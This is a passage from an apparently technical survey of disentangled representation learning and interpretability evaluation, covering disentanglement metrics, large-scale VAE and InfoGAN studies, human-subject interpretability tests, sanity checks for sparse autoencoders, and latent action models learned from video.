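Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the *mutual information gap*, or MIG. For each true factor z_k, it takes the two codes that carry the most information about the factor, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the factor's entropy:

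MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(best code; z_k) − I(second-best code; z_k)] / H(z_k).

With codes for side and speed, the gap is 1 for both factors, so the MIG is 1. With codes for side and match, the gap is 1 for side but 0 for speed, because neither code alone carries information about speed. The MIG is 0.5, although the two codes together determine the overtake exactly. For Gaussian codes rotated by 45°, the two codes carry equal information about each factor, so the MIG is 0.

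*DCI disentanglement*, from Eastwood and Williams (2018), trains a predictor for each true factor and measures how much each predictor relies on each code. A code that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a code that matters equally for all of them scores 0. With two factors, a code whose importance is split 90 to 10 between them scores 0.53. The final score is the average over codes, weighted by their importance.

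All four scores measure agreement with a list of true factors that someone has to choose, partly because of the ambiguity the theorem describes. Duan and colleagues give the example of colour, which can be described by amounts of red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness. A model that learns hue and saturation scores lower if the list contains red, green and blue. Similarly, if a researcher listed side and match as the true factors of overtakes, a model that had learned side and speed would get a MIG of 0.5.

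### Over 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues used these scores, along with two others, to test how reliably existing methods worked. They trained six types of VAE on seven sets of pictures. For each type, they tried six strengths of its added penalty, and they ran each combination from 50 random starting points, or *seeds*, for a total of 6 × 7 × 6 × 50 = 12,600 models.

The data sets were dSprites, three versions of it with added colour, noise or a patch of Munch's *The Scream* as background, and three sets of pictures of cars, toys and simple 3D scenes. The six methods all change the VAE's objective to favour disentangled codes:

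- β-VAE multiplies the usual penalty on the codes by a number β, normally above 1.
- AnnealedVAE lets the codes carry more information as training proceeds, in the hope that they take up one factor at a time.
- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise *total correlation*, a measure of dependence that is 0 when the codes are independent.
- Two versions of DIP-VAE penalise codes that vary together.

Most of these methods aim for independence, which alone cannot resolve the ambiguity. Total correlation is 0 for side and speed, and also for side and match. It is also 0 for Gaussian codes at any angle of rotation and, as Kim and Mnih point out, for codes that carry no information.

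Stronger penalties generally made the codes sampled from the encoder more independent of one another. But researchers normally use the encoder's means, without the sampling noise, and for several methods these means became more dependent as the penalty grew.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, leaving 41% to the random seed. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often beat one with a bad seed and a good setting. No method was best in every case, and no single penalty strength worked well everywhere.

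So a practitioner would need some way to recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues first tried quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the training objective, and found no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Next they tried choosing a setting on one data set, where the factors are known, and using it on another. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model, both judged on a new seed:

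| Tested on | Same score | Another score |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Another data set | 59.3% | 54.9% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The bottom row applies to someone with unlabelled data, and there the advantage over guessing is small. Even a good setting would not show which seeds are good.

The paper acknowledges the study's limits. The pictures are mostly artificial, and their factors are few, independent and evenly distributed. All the models use the same convolutional architecture with ten code dimensions, and only the penalty strength varies, so other architectures might do better. But real data are usually less tidy. For example, drivers who overtake on a particular side may also tend to be faster, in which case independent codes would be the wrong goal.

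Locatello and colleagues also tested whether higher disentanglement scores helped models learn later tasks from fewer examples, and found no reliable benefit. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, covers over 14,000 models on eight data sets. It reports that the scores disagree systematically, partly because they differ in how they define disentanglement and how they estimate the relation between codes and factors. A ranking by one score may therefore not hold under another.

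### How InfoGAN scores on known factors

All of these models were VAEs, so the percentages do not apply to InfoGAN. Theorem 1 still does, because it covers any method that learns only from the observations.

Kim and Mnih's more stable variant of InfoGAN scored poorly on the drawn shapes of dSprites. They gave it one continuous code for each of the four continuous factors and a three-way code for the shape, which ought to have made the task easier. They tried 11 weights for the information term, six numbers of noise inputs and several learning rates, with ten seeds per setting. Even in the best run, the model learned size but no other continuous factor properly, and it appeared to use the three-way shape code for position. Five continuous codes did no better. Kim and Mnih suggested that the method might be sensitive to the design of its networks, which they had not explored much.

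The later results in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* support that suggestion. Its authors began with Kim and Mnih's implementation, limited how sharply the discriminator could respond to small changes in a picture, and gave the generator and discriminator different learning rates. These are general techniques for stabilising a GAN and have nothing to do with factors. On dSprites, they closed the gap with the VAEs:

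| Method | FactorVAE score | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN, as previously reported | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| InfoGAN, stabilised | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| FactorVAE, best FactorVAE score | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| InfoGAN-CR, runs chosen by ModelCentrality | 0.92 | 0.45 |

InfoGAN's poor reputation therefore came largely from unstable training. However, the stabilised InfoGAN equals FactorVAE on only one of the two scores and reaches about half its value on the other. In every row except the last, the researchers also chose the settings using the true factors, which someone with unlabelled data would not have.

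InfoGAN-CR also rewards the generator when an extra network correctly guesses which code two pictures share. The generator makes the two pictures with the same value for that code and random values for the others. The reward should make each code produce a change that is easy to tell apart from the rest. Training begins with pairs whose other codes differ widely, then moves on to harder ones.

The ambiguity between side, speed and match remains, because two overtakes that share the match code are, in principle, as easy to recognise as two that share the speed. If InfoGAN-CR tends to learn speed rather than match, it must be because its networks learn speed more easily.

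Stabilised InfoGAN already has one such preference. Its recognition network guesses each code separately and with a fixed uncertainty, a simplification that Chen and colleagues made for convenience in the original InfoGAN. The InfoGAN-CR paper shows that this adds a hidden term to the objective, which penalises generators whose codes do not fit that simple form. When the network was allowed to model dependence between the codes, the FactorVAE score fell to 0.2, the lowest possible value for five codes, but training also broke down, so the test cannot isolate how much the simplification contributes to disentanglement.

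All the methods tested failed to learn certain factors, such as rotations in three dimensions. Turning a teapot about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order, so the three angles don't act as separate factors. The methods also failed to learn a shape's distance and angle from the centre of the picture when those were the true factors.

### Choosing a run without labels

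If some runs separate the factors and others do not, one reply to the 12,000-model study is to look for the good runs by comparing them with one another. Duan and colleagues assume that disentangled models of the same data resemble each other, whereas entangled ones each mix the factors in a different way. Their *Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking*, or UDR, works as follows:

1. Train many models with the same setting and different seeds.
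2. For two models, measure how closely each code of one follows each code of the other over the data.
3. Give the pair a high score if each active code has one strong partner and no others. Order and sign do not matter.
4. Rate each model by its median score against the others.

The method worked fairly well on 5,400 VAEs, many of them from the 12,000-model study. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of the supervised scores, or 0.60 when it also compared models across settings. The supervised scores had a correlation of 0.67 with one another. Five comparisons per model were enough for a useful ranking.

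UDR has to assume that good runs are common enough to be matched with one another, so a single disentangled model among many entangled ones would score badly. It also tends to favour models that represent only some of the factors, because such models often separate those few more cleanly.

A deeper limitation of UDR is that agreement between runs shows what a type of model tends to learn, which need not be what people would name. If every run on the overtakes learned the match code, the runs would agree perfectly. VAEs tend to learn factors that change the pixels in perpendicular directions, which gives some reason to expect their runs to agree on sensible factors. There is no equivalent argument for InfoGAN, and UDR did poorly there. The InfoGAN-CR runs it chose averaged a FactorVAE score of 0.86, slightly below the 0.88 for all runs.

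The InfoGAN-CR paper introduces ModelCentrality, which relies on a similar assumption but compares the models differently. The method treats one model's codes as the true factors, generates pictures from them, and calculates how well another model's recognition network scores on those pictures. It then picks the model that is closest, on average, to all the others. This raised the FactorVAE score to 0.92, higher than tuning with the true factors had achieved.

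Zhu and colleagues evaluate each model separately. They assume that a factor people would name changes a picture in a simple way, so they vary each code in small steps and add up the visible differences between neighbouring pictures, as measured by an image-recognition network. In their room example, the total was lower when one code controlled the wall and the other the floor than when the codes were rotated. Their assumption therefore distinguishes between rotations that the Gaussian case leaves ambiguous.

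Across 1,800 dSprites models, their measure had a correlation of 0.49 with MIG but only 0.21 with the FactorVAE score. Some models scored well by representing only a few factors. Excluding models with four or fewer active codes raised the correlations to 0.66 and 0.60, but this filter requires knowing roughly how many factors there are.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) looks for separate concepts in language model activations and uses UDR to choose its settings. UDR typically correlated with a measure of how well the method had recovered known concepts. The paper still describes unsupervised model selection as a "notoriously difficult problem", since a low reconstruction error does not show that a model has found the right concepts.

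### A few labels

Labels provide a more direct way to choose a model. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models to find out how many labels are needed. In the first part of the study, they trained models without labels, then calculated scores such as MIG from 100 or 1,000 labelled pictures and used them to pick the best model from each group of 36.

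With MIG or DCI disentanglement, 100 labels (about 0.01% of dSprites) were enough to identify good runs. The method still worked when the researchers reduced each factor to at most five values or replaced 10% of the labels with random ones. It worked somewhat less well when they labelled only two of the factors. Using the labels during training gave better results than using them only to choose a model.

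Theorem 1 does not apply here, because the method observes some of the true factors. The driving example shows how much a few labels help. Suppose someone labels the side in ten overtakes. A code for match or for speed would agree with each label only by chance, with probability 1/2. The probability that it fits all ten, allowing for swapped names, is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512.

As with Ess-InfoGAIL, somebody must know in advance which factors to label. Ten labels for side cannot reveal that drivers also differ in how early they brake. Locatello and colleagues add that choosing a run by looking at its traversals is also a form of supervision, and that researchers should report it as such. The choice among runs for InfoGAN's faces and chairs is an example. (How well people judge such pictures is itself open to testing.)

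### Pairs, time and side information

Extra structure in the data can replace labels. Suppose the recordings come in pairs of overtakes that differ in only one factor. If the codes represent side and speed, exactly one code changes within every pair, but if they represent side and match, a change from left to right at the same speed changes both. A method that requires exactly one code to change per pair can therefore rule out the side and match codes, even if nobody has recorded which factor changed or given it a name.

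*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) turns this idea into a training method, Ada-GVAE. The method builds on β-VAE and averages the codes that the two pictures appear to share, much as Kulkarni and colleagues did with their batches of faces. As *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) explains, Ada-GVAE requires knowing only how many factors change in a pair, not which ones. Under the 2020 paper's assumptions, the factors then become identifiable.

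Ada-GVAE worked best when only one factor changed within each pair. Its results got steadily worse as more factors changed, eventually approaching those of an ordinary β-VAE. Locatello (2021) reports in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that representations learned from pairs were useful for tasks including visual reasoning and generalisation, whereas those in the unsupervised study gave no reliable benefit.

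Someone also has to obtain suitable pairs. Two overtakes by the same driver on the same road might differ only in the side on which the driver passes, but they might also differ in traffic, speed and weather. Successive video frames are easier to collect, but much of what changes between them may be unrelated to the action a model is supposed to identify.

Another approach uses an *auxiliary variable*, an extra observation that affects how the factors vary. In the rooms example, each picture might come from one of two known batches. In the first, wall colour has a variance of 4 and floor colour a variance of 1, and in the second these values are swapped. Codes rotated by 45° have a covariance of half the difference between the two variances, which is 1.5 in the first batch and −1.5 in the second. The rotated codes are therefore not independent within either batch, so a method that requires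 independence in both can reject them. Rescaling the colours before the rotation could remove the covariance in one batch but not both.

Time can serve the same purpose if the factors behave differently in different parts of a recording. Hyvärinen and Morioka used this for nonlinear independent component analysis in 2016, and Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner later extended it to other auxiliary variables. The approach mainly requires that the factors be independent given the auxiliary variable and that their distributions change enough with it. Each factor is then identifiable up to its order and scale of measurement.

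For overtaking, the auxiliary variable might be the road, if drivers tend to pass faster on some roads and more often on the left on others. But the condition fails if drivers on the same road go faster when they pass on the left. Checking this requires knowing which codes stand for side and speed, which unlabelled recordings alone cannot show.

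## What people can and cannot learn by inspecting a factor

Most of the evidence that a code matches a nameable factor comes from looking at outputs, usually in a latent traversal, which changes one code and holds the rest of the input fixed. If a simulated car passes on the left when the code c is 0 and on the right when c is 1, the code caused the difference. This conclusion requires no labels or assumptions about the data.

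Even a convincing set of pictures shows a code's effect only for the displayed values of the code and the noise. The pictures may not establish that the code has the same effect from other starting points, that it changes little else, or that human drivers differ in the same way. One has to know all three to say that the code stands for the side on which a car passes.

### Choosing the run and the name

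Training gives different results from different random starts, so showing only the best run makes a method look more reliable than it is. InfoGAN's face and chair pictures came from the best of five runs. Naming a code only after seeing what it does has a similar effect, because the researcher can pick whichever name fits.

Suppose that ten trajectories contain five left passes and five right passes, and that training has failed completely, so a two-valued code assigns each trajectory 0 or 1 at random. The values have no names yet, so the researcher tries "0 means left" and "0 means right" and keeps whichever fits better. If the first naming is correct for X trajectories, the reported accuracy is max(X, 10 − X)/10, which is always at least 50%.

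| Trajectories matched | Chance in one run | Chance for the best of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 41.0% | 12.1% |
| 7 | 23.4% | 43.9% |
| 8 | 8.8% | 33.7% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Average accuracy | 62% | 74% |

A meaningless code therefore scores 62% on average. The best of five such codes averages 74% and matches at least eight trajectories 44% of the time.

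More data reduces the problem. A random code matched to 80 recordings would average 54%. That is close to the 55.4% that k-means reached on the overtaking data, although Li and colleagues scored single moments rather than whole recordings. InfoGAIL's 81.9% is far too high to result from this kind of luck.

To correct this, the researcher can choose the run and the names using some trajectories and measure accuracy on others, where a random code averages 50%. If there are too few trajectories to split, the researcher can shuffle the labels many times and repeat the whole selection each time, including the choice among runs, to see how high the score gets by chance.

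When there are no labels at all, the researcher has even more freedom in choosing a name. After watching ten passes, they might consider the side, the speed, the braking, the distance to the other car and many other properties. If 20 two-way properties vary independently of the code and of one another, the best of them still matches the code on about 83% of the passes on average. To test a name, the researcher can write it down before generating new outputs. Someone who doesn't know the code values then sorts those outputs by the named property, and the researcher checks whether the sorting agrees with the code.

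### Starting points and side effects

A typical traversal has only a few rows, each with its own starting point. Suppose a code changes the side of passing from 80% of starting points and does something else from the rest. Five randomly chosen rows would all look right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). After five such rows, the failure rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 rows that all look right. The calculation assumes that nobody picked the rows for their appearance and that they cover the situations in which the code will be used, since a code that selects the side on an empty road may do something different in traffic.

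Side effects are easy to miss because a viewer who has already named a factor looks for the named property. If a code moves the car from left to right and also makes it drive 5 km/h faster, a drawing of its path will show only the change of side. The researcher therefore has to measure the other properties too, over many starting points, and report how much each changes. In a driving model, these properties can include safety margins that no picture would show.

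### Finding the word that does not belong

Researchers who studied text ran into these problems before InfoGAN existed. A *topic model* analyses a collection of documents without labels. It represents each topic as a probability distribution over words and each document as a mixture of topics. Papers often printed the most probable words of a few topics and left readers to judge whether they made sense. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, replaced that judgement with a task that has a right answer:

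1. Take the five most probable words in a topic.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask eight people, separately, which one does not belong.

In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple" as the word that doesn't belong. If the topic has no clear meaning, they have to guess and are right about one time in six. One topic contained the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. People don't have to name the topic in this test, so they can't adjust a name to fit the words.

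In a second task, people read the title and opening sentences of a document and picked which of four topics did not belong to it. This tested whether the model assigned sensible topics to documents.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics, using 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Researchers usually compared such models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents. The most elaborate model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted best, and by one of the two measures it did best in five of the six comparisons. But people did worst with its topics, and they usually found the intruder most often with a simpler model. Across all the models, better prediction tended to go with topics that were harder to read.

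Part of the difference may come from the task. Chang and colleagues point out that when topics are correlated, the intruder may come from a closely related topic and be harder to spot. Even so, the experiment shows that a good statistical score cannot replace a test with people, and the same is true of InfoGAN's information bound.

### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested generative models by asking people to use the codes. Each participant sees a starting picture and a target picture, both generated by the same model, and has a slider or a set of buttons for each code. Moving a slider immediately changes the starting picture, which the participant has to match closely enough to the target. They may skip the problem after 30 or 45 seconds. The task is harder when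 one code changes two things, because adjusting it to fix one can undo earlier progress on the other.

They compared this with a more conventional guessing task. Participants saw one output and had to say whether a particular code was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen displayed either latent traversals or sample outputs for each level.

Ninety people took part in the first experiment, with 15 for each combination of task and data set. The data were the drawn shapes of dSprites and a set of curves, each combining a straight line with a wave. Every participant worked with three models. One used the true factors as its codes, one was a VAE, and one was an ordinary autoencoder, whose codes mix the factors heavily. Another 105 people then did the slider task with MNIST digits, 15 for each of seven models. The table gives the average share of problems they solved with five codes:

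| Model | Drawn shapes | Curves | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors as codes | 75% | 83% | – |
| VAE | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| InfoGAN | – | – | 51% |
| β-TCVAE | – | – | 62% |
| β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | – | – | 73% |

(The digits required a less exact match, so the columns are not comparable with one another.)

The slider task clearly separated the true factors from the autoencoder's mixed codes, but the guessing task did not, with either kind of display. On the curves, people who saw sample outputs guessed more accurately for the autoencoder (81%) than for the true factors (65%).

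Interviews with three further participants suggested why. They matched pictures by eye without working out what the codes did, and one described the approach as "blind trust". Some true factors are also hard to see in still pictures. A shape that has turned almost all the way round looks like one that has hardly turned, and the frequency of a wave is nearly invisible when the wave is almost flat. The layout of a traversal matters too. People had trouble with horizontal position, where the shape moved along the row of pictures, but were almost perfect with vertical position. These findings come from one guessing task, and someone studying the same traversals at leisure might well notice that a code moves a shape diagonally.

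InfoGAN's result is notable because its MNIST traversals are the best-known evidence for the method. Participants using InfoGAN solved about half of the problems and rated the difficulty at 5.7 out of 7, about the same as for the ordinary autoencoder (5.6) and well above the model trained with digit labels (3.4). Scores varied widely among the 15 people who used InfoGAN. Ross and colleagues noticed that several participants in the digit experiment never used the buttons for the categorical code. They also excluded anyone who solved no problems, which removed more people from some models than from others and probably made the results for the hardest models look better than they were.

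In a separate experiment, ten students did the slider task and wrote names next to the codes. For one code of the β-TCVAE, their names included "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". For the digit code of the model trained with labels, they wrote "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit". Even the autoencoder's codes got a few names, such as "rotate" and "stretch". A name from one person is therefore weak evidence that the code is interpretable, and asking several people separately and comparing their answers is more informative.

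### One neuron, several meanings

Researchers can also inspect a feature inside a network by finding the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. For one of these numbers, called a neuron, they looked at the ten sentences in a data set that gave it the highest values.

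In a collection of online questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events or opening dates. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who checked only one collection would have had a clear interpretation that seemed well supported.

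To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four data sets, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or randomly drawn ones. Some of the top sentences were for a *random direction*, an arbitrary weighted sum of all 768 numbers.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% |
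| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The random sentences show that the annotators were not finding patterns everywhere. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern for a neuron is no evidence that the neuron is special. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four data sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the effect to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each data set occupies its own region. In a given data set, the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours, and therefore to resemble each other. They recommend testing any interpretation on several data sets. A driving code that seems to mean "left" in a set of overtakes would likewise need testing at junctions and on other roads.

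### Comparisons with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for similar results in AI, where a method finds an explanation in a system known not to contain what the explanation describes.

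Recent examples involve the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a network that approximates another model's internal activations. An SAE has many thousands of features, each with a direction, and it approximates an activation by a weighted sum of the directions of the few features that are active. There are too many features for people to inspect by hand, so researchers use a language model. The language model describes a feature based on texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. The accuracy of these predictions serves as a score for interpretability.

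*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. The interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in smaller models. In a control where a word received a new random representation each time it occurred, the scores were close to chance.

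One possible explanation is that a random network, although it has learned nothing, still processes the same word in a consistent way, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on that word. A description such as "the word *river*" would then be accurate and earn a high score without revealing any learned computation. Heap and colleagues also measured how many distinct words or word fragments activated each feature. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of them, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. The SAEs had found something more complex in the trained models, but the interpretability score did not reflect it.

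Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting value throughout training. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. In a test of targeted editing, it scored 0.73 and the normal SAE scored 0.72. Researchers in this test change features so that, for example, the language model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. The score reflects side effects as well as the intended change.

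Staying "close" to the starting direction still leaves a good deal of room for learning. The rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction, which allows a component of up to 0.6 in a learned direction. That is large in a space with over 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the SAE explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal one. When they instead fixed the part that determines when each feature is active, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Learning therefore matters, but several common scores hardly reflect it.

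They also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. As with the VAEs trained on dSprites, good reconstruction did not mean that a model had found the factors. Retraining can also change which features an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that only 30% of the features in a large SAE were shared across random seeds.

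A random comparison has to suit the claim being tested. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers can randomise all of a network's weights, randomise a single block, rotate its internal representation, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version, and each rules out a different explanation. For an overtaking policy, researchers could use the cloned policy from before adversarial training, when the code should have no effect yet. They could also train the whole system on left passes only and check whether the code still produces two separate paths, as it did for Hausman and colleagues' simulated arm.

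Passing these comparisons shows that a code did not arise by chance, but not that it is the only reasonable one. For example, the code for whether side and speed "match" would easily beat a random code.

### Factors that nobody thought to label

Inspection is still useful. It can reveal factors that no one has listed, which a score based on labels would miss. People noticed InfoGAN's code for face width by looking. Inspection can also show that a model has found an unexpected solution, as when *Directed-Info GAIL* divided a circle into semicircles. It is also a quick way to reject codes, since one traversal in which nothing changes is enough to raise doubts.

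*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features it finds in image models as hypotheses. People should be able to understand the features, test them in controlled experiments and use them to change the model's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. Problems arise when a paper presents a hypothesis as a finding with no evidence beyond the pictures that suggested it.

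Research on mouse behaviour provides an example of a stronger test. *Motion sequencing*, or MoSeq, divides recordings of a moving mouse into short, recurring pieces called syllables, such as a turn, a pause or a dart forwards. *Towards Preclinical Validation of Arbaclofen (R-baclofen) Treatment for 16p11.2 Deletion Syndrome* describes the procedure:

1. Film the mouse with a depth camera, then centre and align the animal in each 80 × 80 pixel frame.
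2. Reduce each frame to ten numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps about 90% of the variance.
3. Fit a generative model that finds how many syllables there are, which movements make up each one, and how often each follows another.
4. Assign every frame to its most likely syllable.

No one labels any behaviour. A researcher could watch clips of each syllable and judge whether they look alike, but this check would have all the weaknesses of a latent traversal.

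Researchers instead tested whether they could identify drugs from the syllables. They gave 673 mice one of 15 drugs, at various doses, or a saline injection, and filmed each mouse for 20 minutes in an empty arena. They counted how often each mouse used each of 90 syllables, and trained a simple linear classifier to identify the drug from the counts. The classifier scored 0.62 on mice that weren't used to train it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A classifier given the animals' position, speed, length and height scored 0.40, and one trained with shuffled drug names scored 0.05. MoSeq found the syllables without using the drug names, so it could not have adjusted the syllables to match the drugs.

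The result shows that the syllables together carry information about something outside the videos, but it is weaker evidence that each syllable is a natural unit of behaviour. A linear classifier could in principle do equally well with 90 different weighted sums of the 90 counts, just as codes for side and match together determine an overtake. Further evidence that the syllables are natural units is that about five of them usually held most of the information that distinguished one drug from all the others. Arbitrary sums would probably have spread that information over many more numbers.

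The syllables also revealed effects that simpler measurements had missed. Mice with a mutation linked to autism are hyperactive and used 16 syllables at abnormal rates. Three antipsychotic drugs reduced their speed. One of the drugs, risperidone, returned seven of the 16 syllables to normal and seven part of the way, but it also altered many others. Sulpiride had nearly the same effect on the 16 but changed fewer of the rest, a difference that speed alone could not have shown.

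An equivalent test for driving would be to check whether a code helps predict data not used in training, such as the same driver's choices on another day. Researchers can also change a driving model's code while the car is moving and measure what happens.

### From a suggestive factor to an established one

Suppose that a code trained on the 80 overtaking recordings appears, in a few traversals, to control the side of passing. The following checks would turn that impression into a finding:

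1. Set aside 20 recordings before training. Choose the run and name the code values using the other 60, then score the 20 once. A random code would get 15 or more right only 2% of the time.
2. Train the model ten times from different seeds, and report how many runs produce the same grouping.
3. Ask several people who do not know the code values to describe the outputs separately, and compare their descriptions.
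4. Draw 60 starting situations at random, switch the code in each, and count how often the side fails to change.
5. In the same 60 situations, measure speed, braking and the distance to the other car, and report every change that accompanies the switch.
6. Run the same analysis on at least 20 comparison models that should not contain the factor. If the real model beats all 20, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.
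7. Repeat the test with other drivers, roads and traffic.
8. Find out whether the code predicts something outside the training data, such as the side the same driver chooses in a later session.
9. State exactly what the evidence supports, and which other codes would have passed the same checks. "This code predicts the side of passing in these recordings" is a much smaller claim than "drivers differ mainly in the side on which they pass".

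## Latent actions learned from unlabelled video, 2018–2026

The 80 overtaking recordings include the driver's actions, but most video has no such record. A dashcam film or a recorded computer game shows what happened, but not which pedal or button caused it. A *latent action* is a code that a model infers from two successive observations, such as two video frames, and is meant to represent the unseen action between them.

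InfoGAN starts with a code and trains the generator to produce images from which that code can be recovered, whereas a latent action model infers its code from two real video frames. The model compresses the difference between the frames into a small code, then reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and the code. A code therefore helps the model if it describes what changed, whether or not the agent caused the change.

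An *exogenous change* is a change in the scene that the agent's action did not cause. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) lists camera motion, moving distractors and background dynamics as examples, and concludes that observations alone are not, in general, enough to identify the true actions uniquely.

*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of a narrow code to learn latent actions from video to a 2018 paper by Rybkin and colleagues. In 2019, Edwards and colleagues introduced ILPO, which tries each of a few discrete codes, selects the one that best predicts the next frame, and trains the prediction model with that code. Codes selected early improve with training and are then selected again, which can leave the others unused.

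### LAPO's inverse and forward models

Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, avoid this search by training a network to infer the code directly. In their method, LAPO, an *inverse dynamics model* takes the frames before and after an action, o_t and o_{t+1}, and outputs a code z_t. A *forward dynamics model* takes o_t and z_t and outputs ô_{t+1}, a prediction of the later frame. Both models also receive one earlier frame. Training adjusts them together to minimise the squared error ‖ô_{t+1} − o_{t+1}‖².

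If the code could hold a whole frame, the inverse model could copy o_{t+1} into it and the forward model could copy it out again. LAPO prevents this with *vector quantisation*, which replaces each code with the nearest entry in a limited learned list, the codebook. The forward model already has the current frame, so the code's limited capacity is best used to describe only how the next frame differs. In a game where nothing moves unless the player acts, the shortest description of that difference is the button the player pressed. Quantisation also makes the model reuse the same codes in different situations, which makes a code less likely to mean "left" in one place and "jump" in another.

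LAPO turns the codes into a policy in three stages:

1. Train the inverse and forward models on video.
2. Label every pair of frames with the inverse model's code, and train a policy by behaviour cloning to predict the code from the current frame.
3. Learn which real action each code stands for, from a few labelled examples or by practising in the game.

Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. The videos came from trained expert policies, so the true actions were available for checking. After 4 million frames of practice, LAPO matched the experts on average and beat them in nine games, while reinforcement learning from scratch reached 44% of the experts' performance. Without any practice, LAPO needed fewer than 256 labelled transitions to match the policy trained from scratch. Adding more labels eventually stopped helping,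 probably because some codes still meant different things in different situations.

To inspect the codes, Schmidt and Jiang projected them onto a plane and coloured each point by the true action. In seven games, including Maze and Miner, the points formed clear clusters that matched the actions, although in BigFish each action had four clusters. In five others, including CoinRun and Jumper, the clusters were more fragmented. These are roughly the games whose screen shows only the area around the player, so each movement reveals scenery that was not in the previous frame. The forward model cannot predict that scenery, so training encourages the inverse model to encode it along with the action.

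Actions with delayed effects cause another problem. If a car starts to slow half a second after the driver brakes, the code for braking will appear half a second late, because it records the visible effect, not the pedal movement.

### Eight codes in Genie

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) used latent actions to let a person control generated video. The training data was 30,000 hours of Internet video from two-dimensional platform games, and the codebook had only eight entries. A separate *dynamics model* learned to generate the next frame from the previous frames and the code. After training, a person supplies a starting picture and chooses one of the eight codes for each new frame, so the inverse model is no longer needed.

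Players have to find out what each code does by trying it, which Bruce and colleagues compare to "learning the buttons on a new controller". They report that each code has the same effect across different starting images. In a separate model trained on robot videos, three of the codes moved the arm down, up and left from each of the starting frames shown.

They also measured how much the codes matter. They generated a video with the codes inferred from a real recording and another with random codes, then compared both with the recording:

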